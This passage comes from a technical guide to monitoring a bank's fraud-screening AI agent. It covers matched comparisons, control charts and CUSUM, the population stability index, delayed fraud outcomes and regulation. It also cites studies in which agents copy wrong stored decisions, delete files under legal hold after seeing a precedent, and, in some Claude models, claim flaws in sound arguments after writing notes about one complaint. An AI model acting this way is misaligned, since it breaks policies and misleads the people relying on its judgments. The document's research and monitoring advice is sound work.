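The bank can also test the matching with a replay, in which it runs one unchanged version of the agent on the matched transfers from both months. Since the version is the same, any difference in flag rates beyond chance must come from the transfers. If the agent flags 12% of the March transfers and 8% of their April matches, the matching has missed something that affects the agent's decisions.

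### Asking people to judge the pairs

To check whether the bank chose the right facts, which no statistic can show, people who know the policy can read pairs of transfers and judge whether the policy gives any reason to treat them differently. These reviewers shouldn't see the decisions, because someone who knows that the agent flagged only one of the two will look for a reason why. It also helps to hide the calculated distance and the dates, since a reviewer who sees the dates might justify different treatment by assuming that the policy had changed in between.

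Suppose reviewers read 200 pairs of cases that the bank's method had matched, 24 of which got different decisions. They reject 30 pairs as not comparable, including 14 of the 24. That leaves 10 pairs with different decisions out of 170, or 6% instead of 12%. More than half of the apparent inconsistency came from bad matches. The reviewers' reasons for rejecting pairs also show which facts the method should have included.

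The sample should include pairs that fell just outside the maximum distance. If reviewers judge 40 of 100 such pairs comparable, the limit is too strict and the bank is discarding useful comparisons. At least two people should judge each pair independently, so the bank can measure how often they agree. The bank shouldn't expect a formula to settle whether two transfers are alike if experienced investigators can't agree.

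### When different groupings give different answers

Reviewers may accept several ways of grouping transfers, and these can lead to opposite conclusions. In the two-week example, suppose that 700 transfers in each week stayed within the country and 300 went abroad, including all the high-risk ones, and that other banks had reported some of the high-risk payees for fraud. In week 1, the agent flagged all 75 high-risk transfers to reported payees and 5 of the other 25 (20%). In week 2, it flagged all 80 to reported payees and 40 of the other 120 (33%). These figures fit the same totals as before. The share of all high-risk transfers that the agent flagged fell from 80% to 60%, but the share rose among those to unreported payees and stayed the same among those to reported payees.

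| Grouping | Week 2's flag rate at week 1's mix | Change due to decisions (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic or foreign | 12.8% | +3.0 |
| Low or high risk | 6.9% | −2.9 |
| Low or high risk, with high risk split by reports about the payee | 9.2% | −0.6 |

If we group the transfers by destination, the case mix didn't change, so the whole rise in the flag rate seems to come from stricter decisions. If we group them by risk, the agent became more lenient. Splitting the high-risk transfers by whether the payee had been reported reverses part of that finding. The agent treated reported payees just as before and became stricter with the rest. The flag rate for high-risk transfers fell only because the share of them that went to reported payees dropped from 75% to 40%.

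Philosophers call this the reference class problem. The probability we assign to an event can depend on how we classify it, and the event itself doesn't determine which classification is correct. In *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007), Hájek argues that versions of this problem affect major interpretations of probability other than the frequency interpretation, including those that treat probability as a degree of belief. Many regard it as a problem only for people who define probability as a frequency.

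The bank can still reject some groupings. Another bank's report about a payee ought to affect the decision, so an analysis that leaves it out is hard to defend as a test of whether the agent treats comparable transfers alike. The comparison by destination is still useful to a regulator who wants to know whether people who send money abroad now face more delays, and it correctly shows that they do. The bank can't simply choose the finest grouping available, because each further split leaves fewer transfers per group, and the 20% flag rate for unreported payees in week 1 already rests on only 25 transfers. Splitting by another relevant fact might also reverse the result again.

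Gupta and Kamble argue that, even without an agreed measure of similarity, an organisation should at least be consistent under some reasonable measure, because otherwise it will struggle to answer claims of discrimination. They add that the organisation would ideally publish its measure. A bank that fears publication would help fraudsters could give its measure to the regulator instead.

The bank should write down its chosen grouping before looking at the decisions. Rosenbaum and Rubin (2023), in *Propensity scores in the design of observational studies for causal effects*, count everything done before looking at the outcomes as part of a study's design. King and Nielsen show that a researcher who picks one result after seeing several will generally end up with a biased answer, even if each method is unbiased on its own. Suppose an agent hasn't changed and an analyst tries five groupings,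 each with a standard error of 0.75 points. If the five results were independent, the largest would average about 0.9 points above zero. Groupings of the same transfers give related results, so the bias would be smaller in practice, but it wouldn't disappear.

The bank should therefore name one main grouping and a few alternatives in advance, and report the results for all of them. If the agent looks more lenient under every defensible grouping, the conclusion doesn't depend on the choice. If the results differ between groupings, as they do here, the bank should report the difference and identify the fact that causes it.

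*Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* argues that statistical tools can reduce the problem when someone makes many predictions at once, but can't solve it for one individual. Likewise, the bank can show that its flag rates for many kinds of transfer have stayed steady, but this doesn't establish which other customers are comparable to the retired customer whose payment it held up in March. For her, the bank has to point to a fact about her transfer and explain why its policy treats that fact as a reason to flag.

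## Comparing live decisions week by week

Once the bank has settled which transfers are comparable, it can check the agent's real decisions every week. This picks up problems that a replay with stored data would miss, such as a customer database that times out at busy hours. The bank also doesn't have to run the agent again. But it doesn't choose which transfers arrive, so it has to work out how many flags each week's transfers should have produced before it can tell whether the agent has changed.

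### Expected and observed flags

Walter Shewhart pioneered control charts in the 1920s to monitor factory production, according to *Risk adjusted EWMA control chart based on support vector machine*, and hospitals now use them to follow the results of surgery. A control chart plots a measurement over time, with limits that it should rarely cross unless something has changed. The bank can build one in five steps:

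1. Choose a reference period, such as eight ordinary weeks in which investigators found the agent's decisions acceptable.
2. Fix the groups, using only facts that the bank had before the agent decided.
3. Calculate each group's flag rate in the reference period.
4. Every week, multiply the number of transfers in each group by that group's reference rate and add up the results. The total is the expected number of flags, E.
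5. Subtract E from the observed number of flags, O, and follow the difference.

Unlike the standardised flag rate, which applies new flag rates to the old case mix, this method applies the old rates to the new mix. The bank can compare the result directly with the week's flags.

Suppose the reference rates are 2% for low-risk transfers and 80% for high-risk ones. In a week with 900 low-risk and 100 high-risk transfers, the bank expects 900 × 0.02 + 100 × 0.80 = 98 flags. If n is the number of transfers in a group and r its reference rate, the standard deviation of the week's flags is

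√(Σ n × r × (1 − r)) = √(17.64 + 16) = 5.8

An unchanged agent would therefore flag between about 87 and 109 transfers in 95% of such weeks.

The table shows invented data for seven weeks. From week 4, the agent's odds of flagging any transfer are a quarter lower than in the first three weeks. Odds are the probability of a flag divided by the probability of a clearance. For a high-risk transfer, the odds fall from 4 to 3, which lowers the probability of a flag from 80% to 75%. For a low-risk transfer, the probability falls from 2% to about 1.5%.

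| Week | Low-risk transfers | High-risk transfers | Expected flags | Observed flags | Difference | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900 | 100 | 98 | 101 | +3 | +3 |
| 2 | 800 | 200 | 176 | 174 | −2 | +1 |
| 3 | 900 | 100 | 98 | 96 | −2 | −1 |
| 4 | 850 | 150 | 137 | 127 | −10 | −11 |
| 5 | 900 | 100 | 98 | 88 | −10 | −21 |
| 6 | 900 | 100 | 98 | 90 | −8 | −29 |
| 7 | 800 | 200 | 176 | 163 | −13 | −42 |

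The ordinary flag rate is misleading again, because in week 7 it was 16.3%, higher than in any other week except week 2. None of the weekly differences is statistically significant at the 5% level, but the running total shows that the agent has fallen short every week since week 4.

Cordier, Prieur and colleagues (2024), in *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart*, describe charts of observed minus expected results as simple and intuitive for surgeons without statistical training. But it is hard to decide when a running total has gone too far, because chance differences add up. After 52 weeks with no real change, the total has a standard deviation of 5.8 × √52, or about 42. A total of −42 is fairly surprising after seven weeks but would be unremarkable after a year.

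### The risk-adjusted cumulative sum

A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, solves this by discarding evidence that points away from the change it is designed to detect. A plain CUSUM can signal just because a hospital has started treating sicker patients. In 2000, Stefan Steiner and colleagues published a version that adjusts for each patient's risk before surgery, and the same formula works for transfers.

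Let p be the reference flag rate for a transfer's group, and let R be the change in the odds that the bank wants to detect, here 0.75. If the odds had changed by that much, the probability of a flag would be

q = Rp / (1 − p + Rp)

Each decision gets a score, W, of the same kind as in the sequential test for a new version of the agent:

W = ln(q / p) if the agent flags the transfer

W = ln((1 − q) / (1 − p)) if the agent clears it

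For a high-risk transfer, a clearance scores +0.223 and a flag scores −0.065. For a low-risk transfer, a clearance scores only +0.005 and a flag scores −0.283, because the agent nearly always clears these transfers.

The chart adds each new score to its previous value but never goes below zero:

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + W_t)

The chart signals when S reaches a limit, h. It keeps running, unlike the sequential test, which ends with a verdict. S has a floor at zero so that a long run of ordinary weeks can't push it low enough to hide a later fall.

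If the bank updates the chart once a week, the week's score simplifies to

W_week = O × ln(R) − Σ n × ln(1 − p + Rp)

where the sum runs over the groups. With the bank's rates, this is 0.0050 for every low-risk transfer plus 0.2231 for every high-risk one, minus 0.2877 for every flag. A week with 900 low-risk and 100 high-risk transfers scores zero at about 93 flags, so the chart ignores shortfalls of fewer than about five. For the seven invented weeks, it gives:

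| | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 | Week 5 | Week 6 | Week 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Week's score** | −2.23 | −1.42 | −0.79 | +1.20 | +1.51 | +0.93 | +1.75 |
| **Chart value, S** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.20 | 2.71 | 3.64 | 5.39 |

If the chart is updated weekly and its limit is h, an unchanged agent will run for an average of at least e^h weeks before a false alarm. For a limit of 5, that is at least 148 weeks, or nearly three years. The chart passes that limit in week 7. It was last at zero in week 3, so the bank should first look for something that changed around week 4, such as a new model or a revised instruction.

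This chart detects only falls. To detect rises as well, the bank needs a second chart with R set above 1, which will add some false alarms.

The bank may also want a separate chart for each group. If only the high-risk flag rate had fallen to 75%, a typical week would have had 93 flags and added almost nothing to the combined chart's score, so that chart could have taken months to signal. A chart for the high-risk group alone would have gained about 0.74 a week and usually signaled after about seven weeks.

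Steiner and Woodall (2016), in *Debate*, compared the risk-adjusted CUSUM with the variable life-adjusted display, a running total that many hospitals use. In their simulations, the CUSUM was better at detecting changes in the rate of adverse events. They suggest that hospitals that want to keep the display should run a CUSUM in the background to raise the alarms. The bank could do the same and show managers the running total, because it is counted in flags, which they understand.

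### False alarms and missed changes

Testing each week's flags separately at the 5% level would be simpler, but the chance of at least one false alarm in a year would be 1 − 0.95⁵², or 93%. If the bank tested ten kinds of transfer every week, it could expect 26 false alarms a year, and its staff would probably learn to ignore the alarms.

Testing at the stricter 0.1% level lowers the chance of a false alarm within a year to about 5%, but it also makes real changes harder to catch. In a week with 900 low-risk and 100 high-risk transfers, the test would have less than a 5% chance of catching the change in the invented example, compared with 37% at the 5% level. The CUSUM does better because it combines evidence from several weeks.

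How many cases the bank needs depends mostly on how small a change it wants to detect. To have an 80% chance of finding a change from p₁ to p₂ with a single test at the 5% level, each of the two periods needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

cases. With the numbers of transfers in an ordinary week, this gives:

| Change in flag rate | Cases per period | Time needed |
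|---|---|---|
| High risk, 80% to 70% | 290 | 3 weeks |
| High risk, 80% to 75% | 1,090 | 11 weeks |
| Low risk, 2% to 1% | 2,310 | 2.6 weeks |

Detecting a change half as large takes roughly four times as many cases. A long reference period reduces the number of recent cases needed. If the period is long enough for the bank to treat the flag rate from it as exact, about 140 recent cases are enough to detect a fall from 80% to 70%.

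Eight weeks isn't long enough to estimate the reference rates precisely. With 800 high-risk and 7,200 low-risk transfers, the rates have standard errors of about 1.4 and 0.16 percentage points. The expected number of flags could easily be wrong by two every week, always in the same direction. After a year, the running total would be off by about 100 even if the agent hadn't changed. The CUSUM is less affected by an error of this size because it ignores small shortfalls, but it would still raise false alarms more often than the formula predicts.

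These calculations also assume that every decision is independent of the others, which isn't true if one customer makes many transfers. Suppose the week's 100 high-risk transfers come from 25 customers who each make four. If the agent flags one transfer by a customer, it will probably flag the others too. Let m be the number of transfers per customer and ρ the correlation between decisions about the same customer. The variance is then larger by a factor of

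1 + (m − 1) × ρ

With a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 2.5, so 100 transfers give as much information as 40 independent ones. The bank would need 725 high-risk transfers per period instead of 290. A test that didn't correct for the correlation would raise a false alarm more than 20% of the time instead of 5%.

The CUSUM is especially vulnerable if the same customers return every week. A company that starts paying an unusual supplier each Friday would add the same difference every week, and the chart would count each repeat as new evidence. To measure the real uncertainty, the bank can repeatedly draw customers at random from its records, keeping each customer's transfers together, and recalculate the result for each draw.

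Many monitoring systems compare each week with the few weeks before it, which keeps the reference period up to date but can hide slow drift. Suppose the flag rate for high-risk transfers starts at 80% and falls by half a percentage point every week. Each new week is only 1.25 points below the average of the previous four, far less than the chance variation in 100 transfers. The gap would stay that small every week, but after a year the rate would have fallen to 54%. With a fixed reference period, the gap would reach 10 points by week 20.

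A fixed reference period eventually goes out of date too. If the bank adopts a new policy, it needs a new reference period starting that day, but it should keep the old rates and record how much the rates changed with each replacement. Otherwise, a series of small changes would hide drift in the same way.

### Changed cases or changed decisions

When the chart signals, either the agent or the transfers within a group may have changed. Banks often monitor their inputs with the population stability index, or PSI, which compares how cases are spread over a set of categories at two times. If e is a category's share in the reference period and a is its share now, then

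PSI = Σ (a − e) × ln(a / e)

If the share of high-risk transfers rises from 10% to 20%, the index is

(0.2 − 0.1) × ln(0.2 / 0.1) + (0.8 − 0.9) × ln(0.8 / 0.9) = 0.081

A common rule of thumb is to ignore values below 0.1 and treat those above 0.25 as a large shift. By that rule, the bank would ignore this change, even though the change raises expected flags from 98 to 176 per 1,000 transfers. The index measures how far the mix has moved, whether or not the move matters for the decisions.

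Small samples create the opposite error. With k categories and samples of n and m cases, chance alone produces an average index of about (k − 1) × (1/n + 1/m). If the bank sorts 100 high-risk transfers from each of two weeks into ten bands by amount, this average is 0.18, so the rule would usually indicate a shift where there was none. The formula also divides by zero if a category was empty in the reference period, as it would be for payments to a company that opened last week. Programs usually replace the zero with a small number, and the result depends heavily on which number they use.

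The PSI is still useful for finding changes in facts that the groups leave out. If the chart signals a fall for high-risk transfers and their amounts have also shifted sharply downwards, milder cases may explain the fall. But separate indices for amount and country would miss a change in how the two combine, such as large payments moving from domestic to foreign payees while small ones move the other way.

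An index calculated on inputs can't detect a change in the agent's decisions. If it is calculated on the decisions, it detects only net change, so it would be zero in the replay where 40 decisions flipped each way. If the flag rate for high-risk transfers fell from 80% to 70%, the index would be 0.054, which is too small to count as a change under the rule of thumb.

A better way to separate the two explanations is to run a fixed set of old transfers through the current agent every week, with frozen tool responses, and compare the results with the live chart.

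| Live chart | Weekly replay of fixed transfers | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Signals | More flips than the noise floor | The agent changed |
| Signals | No more flips than the noise floor | The incoming transfers, the live tools or the customer data changed |
| No signal | More flips than the noise floor | The agent changed, but its new decisions cancel out or affect few current transfers |

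The replay needs enough old cases to detect a change as small as the one that set off the chart. In the invented example, the change affects only about 5% of high-risk transfers and 0.5% of low-risk ones, so a few dozen cases would be too few.

### Fraud that adapts and outcomes that arrive late

The agent's decisions also influence which transfers arrive later. Once criminals start sending 3,900 euros to stay below the bank's 4,000-euro threshold, their payments fall into the low-risk group. If the agent recognises them by other signs, it will flag more low-risk transfers than expected, and a chart designed to detect rises will signal even though the agent's standard hasn't changed. If the agent doesn't recognise them, the chart won't signal, even though customers are losing money.

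The bank can't tell whether a change in the agent's decisions was an improvement until it knows which transfers were fraudulent, which can take months. Suppose customers report half of all frauds within two weeks and nearly all within three months. In mid-April, the bank will know about almost every fraud among the transfers its agent cleared in early January, but only about half of those from the end of March. If the bank compares these counts directly, the agent will seem to have missed half as many frauds in late March, even if its performance hadn't changed. The bank can avoid this by counting, for both periods, only frauds that customers reported within two weeks of the transfer.

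Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, found that this problem is widespread. Their report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) draws on three workshops and 87 papers. They cite research describing the correct answers for deployed systems as "often delayed, costly, or entirely unavailable". Workshop participants also asked how to set baselines and how large a deviation should trigger a review.

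Outcomes that the bank never learns are harder to correct for, because investigators rarely examine cleared transfers. Suppose investigators confirmed fraud in 40 of 80 flagged high-risk transfers in the reference period and now confirm it in 40 of 75. The agent could have dropped five false alarms without missing any fraud, but the figures would be the same if the number of frauds had risen from 40 to 45 and the agent had cleared the other five.

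The only way to find out is to investigate some transfers that the agent cleared. This is practical in the high-risk group, which has only about 25 a week. The low-risk group has nearly 900. If the bank checks a random 5% of them and finds one fraud, its best estimate is that there were 20, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1 to 110. The bank would need many weeks of sampling to learn whether the agent had begun to miss more fraud in that group. It should also start sampling during the reference period so that it has something to compare the later results with.

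### Observations of deployed agents

Very little published evidence shows how deployed agents' decisions change from week to week. Vasilyev's daily tests used questions he chose himself, and Khatchadourian's agents decided invented cases. Anthropic's account of the faults in Claude Code concerns an agent in daily use, but it comes from the company itself and explains a decline that users had already noticed. Rao and colleagues report repeated calls for guidance on field studies and call live comparisons of different models' performance "under-published".

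*Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) is about the "behavioral degradation" of groups of agents over long periods, but its results come entirely from simulation. Rath modelled 847 workflows in business automation, finance and compliance, with up to 1,847 interactions each, and gave the simulated agents behaviour patterned on models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus.

In the simulation, agents showed detectable drift after a median of 73 interactions. The success rate was 87.3% for stable systems and 50.6% for those that had drifted. Three remedies together reduced drift by 81.5%. One of them adds examples of the agent's early behaviour to its instructions. These numbers depend on how Rath programmed the simulated agents to drift, so they aren't evidence that real agents get worse at this rate, or at all.

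Rath's Agent Stability Index could in principle be applied to real records. It is a weighted average of 12 measures, including the similarity of outputs, the order of tool calls and how often people have to intervene. Each measure runs from 0 to 1, where 1 is perfectly stable. The index is calculated over windows of 50 interactions, and a score below 0.75 for three windows in a row counts as drift.

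Averaging so many measures makes the index insensitive to a severe change in one of them. Human intervention has a weight of 0.20 / 3, or about 0.067. If that measure fell from 1 to 0 while the others stayed perfect, the index would still be 0.93, far above the alarm level. Rath's baseline is also short, covering the first 20 interactions, in which the bank's agent would flag about two transfers. A bank would learn more by tracking a few of the measures on separate charts.

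### What official texts ask for

US banks long relied on a 2011 supervisory letter, SR 11-7, for guidance on monitoring their models. In April 2026, three regulators replaced it with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The new guidance recommends that banks keep monitoring whether a model performs as expected when products, clients or market conditions change. It also recommends comparing the model's outputs with real outcomes and considering changes to the model if the two keep differing by more than the bank's own thresholds.

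However, a footnote excludes generative and agentic AI from the guidance, calling them "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance could cover a conventional statistical model that calculates the customer's risk score, but not the agent that reads the score. Even for the models it covers, the guidance sets no enforceable standards and lets banks decide how often to monitor. It mainly addresses banks with more than $30 billion in assets. *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, announced that the regulators would ask for information about banks' use of AI agents.

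On 4 November 2026, the OCC issued a framework for its examiners that covers agents. *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026), a summary by the law firm Steptoe, says that under the framework, validating a system once may not be enough if its outputs vary or if updates to the model or its prompts change its behaviour. According to National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework*, banks should consider keeping enough records to reconstruct an AI system's significant actions. National Law Review's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems* notes that examiners may look more closely at systems that release fraud holds, which is close to what the bank's agent does when it clears a transfer.

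The framework creates no new requirements and the NIST report sets none, but examiners are already asking questions. Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report, says that US regulators want to know how banks monitor their agents' actions and whether they can track and audit the agents' decisions. A bank with a complete decision record and a weekly chart would have a good answer.

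The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to monitor them after release and keep a written plan for doing so. Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* explains that the European Commission no longer has to set a mandatory template for these plans, but must publish guidance with a suggested one by 2 September 2027.

The date the duty takes effect is less clear. Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems becomes applicable* gives 2 August 2026. But the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main rules for high-risk systems, including those that determine which systems are high-risk. These rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act, such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. Until then, the monitoring duty may have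 little practical effect.

The duty may never apply to the bank's agent. The Act's entry on credit scoring makes an exception for systems that detect financial fraud, so an agent that only flags suspicious transfers is probably not high-risk. If the bank also used it to decide who could borrow, the exception would not cover that use.

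## Agents that read their own past decisions

The bank could try to make its agent more consistent by showing it similar past transfers and the decisions made on them before it decides a new one. Many agents already store past work for this kind of reuse. But an agent that reads its past decisions can match them by copying, which makes the agreement harder to interpret.

### How the agent gets its precedents

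Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, describe the usual cycle. At the bank, it would have four steps:

1. The software stores each transfer with the agent's decision.
2. When a new transfer arrives, the software measures how similar it is to each stored one, often with embeddings, and picks the closest few.
3. It adds those transfers and their decisions to the model's input, next to the policy and the new transfer.
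4. The agent decides, and the software may add the new decision to the store for later use.

The agent uses the retrieved cases as precedents, much as a court uses earlier judgments. Some agents store rules or summaries drawn from past cases, either alongside the cases or instead of them.

### Changing the recorded decisions and the facts

A precedent consists of facts and a recorded decision, and either could influence the agent. In *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) varied the two separately. They paraphrased nine public policies, such as Airbnb's refund rules, and wrote 310 customer requests meant to be close calls. They kept the 65 that the model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash approved in one, two or three of four tries when it saw no precedents.

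For each request, the case author wrote six near-copies with one to five details changed. By the author's reading of the policy, three should be approved and three denied. The model saw one set of three at a time, with the recorded decisions all "approve", all "deny", or not shown. Its instructions were always to apply the written criteria to the facts of the new request. It decided each request six times under each condition.

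In one example, a customer asks the games shop Steam to refund a game she bought nine days earlier and played for three hours, because an update removed its online co-op mode. The policy guarantees a refund within 14 days of purchase if the game was played for under two hours, and leaves other requests to the reviewer's discretion. The three near-copies of her request that deserved denial made the same complaint, but one was about in-game currency, one came from an account banned from the game, and one was about a game bought 200 days earlier and played for 120 hours.

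Without precedents, DeepSeek approved the request in one of six tries. It approved in none of six tries when the precedents were marked "deny" and in all six when the same precedents were marked "approve". In one of those six approvals, its explanation cited "similar past cases". The model followed the precedents marked "approve" even though their facts contradicted that decision.

The table shows the approval rate across all 65 requests. Without precedents, it was 55.1%.

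| Recorded decisions | Precedents' facts favour approval | Precedents' facts favour denial |
|---|---|---|
| All "approve" | 44.1% | 73.6% |
| None shown | 33.1% | 59.2% |
| All "deny" | 5.6% | 28.7% |

Switching the recorded decisions from "deny" to "approve" raised approval by an average of 41.7 points (95% confidence interval 31.3 to 52.0), with increases of 38.5 points in one column and 44.9 in the other.

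The precedents' facts had the opposite effect. When no decisions were shown, the approval rate was 26.2 points lower with precedents whose facts favoured approval than with those whose facts favoured denial (interval 12.8 to 40.0), possibly because a customer's three hours of play looked excessive compared with the less than two hours played by each of the three customers in the precedents.

In an accurate record, these two effects partly cancel. The model approved 44.1% of requests after seeing correctly approved precedents and 28.7% after correctly denied ones, a gap of only 15 points. Both rates are below the 55.1% it approved without precedents, so accurate precedents of either kind made the model stricter. A bank that tested its agent only with accurate records could easily underestimate how strongly the recorded decisions affect it.

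The effect of the recorded decisions also appeared in other models. On policies of six invented organisations, switching the decisions raised approval by 53.7 points for DeepSeek, 31.2 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and 30.9 for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5. On the public policies, Luna's approval rose by 32.7 points when the decisions were switched and fell by 21.0 when the facts favoured approval. Letting DeepSeek reason before answering reduced the effect on the invented policies from 55.1 to 37.5 points. Reasoning also made DeepSeek much stricter when it had no recorded decisions, which may explain part of the reduction.

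### Whether the facts corrected mistakes

To check whether the facts in the precedents corrected the model by revealing that a request lacked something decisive, three people judged 40 of the public-policy requests from the written policy alone. They agreed on "approve" or "deny" for 39. A correction should mainly lower approval on requests that people would deny. Precedents with approvable facts lowered approval by 23.3 points on the 20 requests that people denied, but also by 24.6 points on the 19 they approved, where the change moved the model away from the human answer.

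With so few requests, the difference between the groups could be as large as about 25 points in either direction. The drop among requests that people approved is clearer, with an interval of 10.5 to 40.4 points. Yao and colleagues couldn't tell whether the model was responding to whatever a request lacked, decisive or not, or whether seeing strong cases made it stricter in general.

### Less similar precedents and clearer cases

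The recorded decisions mattered much less when the precedents were less similar to the request. In another run, each request also received the near-copies of a different request under the same policy. The effect of switching the recorded decisions fell from 42.7 points to 9.0, with an interval that reached zero. The effect of the facts fell less, from 29.0 points to 22.3. Many bank customers repeat almost the same payment every month, so near-copies may be common in the bank's store.

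The recorded decisions also had little effect on 72 other requests, most of which DeepSeek had always approved or always denied. Switching the decisions changed the approval rate by 4.0 points. But the precedents for these 72 all came from different requests, and such precedents had little effect even on close calls.

Luna's results suggest that reading precedents can change an agent's decision even on a transfer it would otherwise always decide the same way. Without precedents, Luna made the same decision in all six tries on 45 of the 65 requests. With near-copies as precedents, switching the recorded decisions still moved its approval rate on those 45 by 27.2 points.

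### Deciding the stored cases again

To keep wrong stored decisions from changing new ones, the bank could have a model decide each retrieved case again from its facts and show that result instead of the stored decision. Yao and colleagues tested four versions of this check on a store in which they had reversed 25% of the decisions at random. They aimed to cut the resulting shift in new decisions by at least 70%, but the four versions cut it by 31% to 50%.

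That measure also counted the checking model's mistakes. A later analysis measured only the shift in the direction of the reversed records, which fell from 18.3 points to between −2.0 and 5.9. When the reversed records were the ones that retrieval ranked highest, the shift fell from 40.2 points to between 4.9 and 9.8. Hiding the recorded decisions worked about as well against random errors, leaving a shift of 2.9 points, but less well against errors in the highest-ranked records, leaving a shift of 16.7 points.

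Checking may also make an agent's decisions less repeatable. With an accurate store, 14.7% of decisions on these borderline requests differed when the agent ran again without checking. With checking, 21.6% to 30.4% differed from an ordinary run, although the increase was statistically clear for only one of the four versions.

### Agents that pass on stored errors

An agent that adds its own decisions to the store can carry its mistakes into later decisions. Xiong and colleagues studied an agent that answered questions about medical records, one that planned a car's path and one that identified attacks on a network. The more a retrieved task resembled the new one, the more the agent's output resembled the stored output.

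This doesn't prove copying, because similar tasks often have similar right answers. The researchers therefore gave the driving agent the same retrieved tasks but replaced its stored outputs with correct ones. It did better with the correct outputs, and the gap widened over time when it stored everything it produced. The table shows the percentage of tasks each agent got right under different rules for adding to the store.

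| What the agent added to its store | Medical records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.9 | 40.5 | 60.3 |
| Every output | 13.0 | 32.5 | 60.0 |
| Outputs that a language model approved | 31.4 | 37.0 | 60.7 |
| Outputs that passed a check against the right answer | 38.9 | 50.9 | 63.3 |

The first two agents performed worse when they stored everything than when they stored nothing, but storing everything hardly affected the third, whose work is most like screening transfers. Most of the experiments used the older GPT-4o-mini, so the effects may differ in size for current agents.

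The bank can't use the strictest rule directly, because it doesn't know the right answer when a transfer arrives. It could store only decisions that investigators have confirmed. But investigators mostly examine flagged transfers, so most of the stored decisions would be flags, and the agent might start to flag too many transfers.

### Errors that return after deletion

Deleting a bad rule may not remove its effects. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) describes a cycle called error reproduction. Suppose the bank's agent writes a rule in June that payments to a new payment company are safe, and the bank deletes the rule in July after investigators find fraud there. The store still contains records of hundreds of cleared payments to the company, and the agent may read them and write the same rule again.

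Wang and colleagues compared agents that kept such rules with agents that wrote new guidance for each task and then discarded it. Discarding the guidance raised success rates by 3 to 28 percentage points in four settings. In most of six settings, a new rule was also more likely to be harmful if the agent had been using harmful rules when it produced the records the new rule was based on. The largest gap was 55 percentage points. But the researchers called a rule harmful if tasks that used it succeeded less often, and the agent may have used some rules mainly on hard tasks, so they don't claim that harmful rules caused new ones.

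An agent can also draw too broad a lesson from a harmless event. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) had five Claude models write notes after a user complained that uncritical feedback had let errors through, then loaded the notes into new sessions. Four of the five models claimed to find flaws in 46% to 65% of sound arguments, compared with at most 4% without notes. If the bank's agent made a similar note after an investigator complained about a missed fraud, it could become stricter with every customer. Its decisions might then agree well with each other but not with those it made before the note.

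### Why agreement with the record can mislead

Suppose the agent copies the recorded decision on a similar transfer with probability c. Otherwise, it decides for itself and flags with probability p, as it did when it made the earlier decision. The probability that the new decision agrees with the old one is

c + (1 − c) × [p² + (1 − p)²]

If p is 0.5 and c is 0.8, the two decisions agree 90% of the time, compared with 50% if the agent never copied. The agent would look consistent even on transfers it would otherwise decide at random. It would also repeat its chance decision about the first customer for most similar customers later, clearing them if it cleared her and delaying them if it flagged her.

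Copied decisions also provide less evidence of consistency than the same number of independent decisions. If 50 of April's decisions copy one March decision, their agreement doesn't show that the agent would have reached that decision 50 times on its own.

A replay can be even more misleading. By April, the store contains the March transfers, so the software may retrieve the same transfer the agent is deciding, along with its March decision. The bank should restore the store to its state just before the original decision. Comparisons between customers can also mislead. If the bank uses the agent's retrieval similarity measure to pair customers, it will often pair a customer with the one whose decision the agent copied. Each decision record should therefore list the precedents the agent saw.

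### Tests that separate copying from a standard

To test whether the agent copies its past decisions, the bank can change the ones the agent reads. It can do this in a duplicate of the store so that the test doesn't affect real customers.

| Test | An agent that copies | An agent with a stable standard |
|---|---|---|
| Turn retrieval off | Disagrees with its past decisions more often | Disagrees about as often as before |
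| Reverse the recorded decisions | Follows the reversed decisions | Keeps its decision where the policy settles the answer |
| Change one decisive fact in the new transfer | Still follows the precedent | Changes its decision as the policy requires |

The bank should run each transfer at least twice with retrieval and twice without, because an agent's decisions can vary between identical runs. In *Don't Just Trust Your Memory*, Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026) reran an agent without memory and found that it failed 9.7% of the tasks it usually solved. Yao and colleagues also tested whether the lookup itself affected decisions by including one that returned no cases, and found no clear effect.

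If disagreement rises when retrieval is off, the agent may have been copying the precedents, or it may have learned from them how the bank applies a vague policy. The other two tests help distinguish these explanations.

**Altered records.** The bank should reverse the recorded decisions and change nothing else. In the simple model above, the agent flags with probability c + (1 − c)p if the recorded decision is "flag" and (1 − c)p if it is "clear". The difference is c, the probability of copying. DeepSeek's 41.7 points would correspond to a c of about 0.42 on close calls, though real agents don't separate copying from deciding so cleanly.

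Tian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents*, varied an agent's earlier decision within a session. In one task, the agent had to delete old files but keep any under an active legal hold. It first came to a file whose hold had been lifted, which it was right to delete, and four items later to a similar file still on hold. In the worst of 13 models, 47.1% of runs had no violation, compared with 94.5% when the earlier file was an ordinary one. The smallest drop was 0.3 percentage points.

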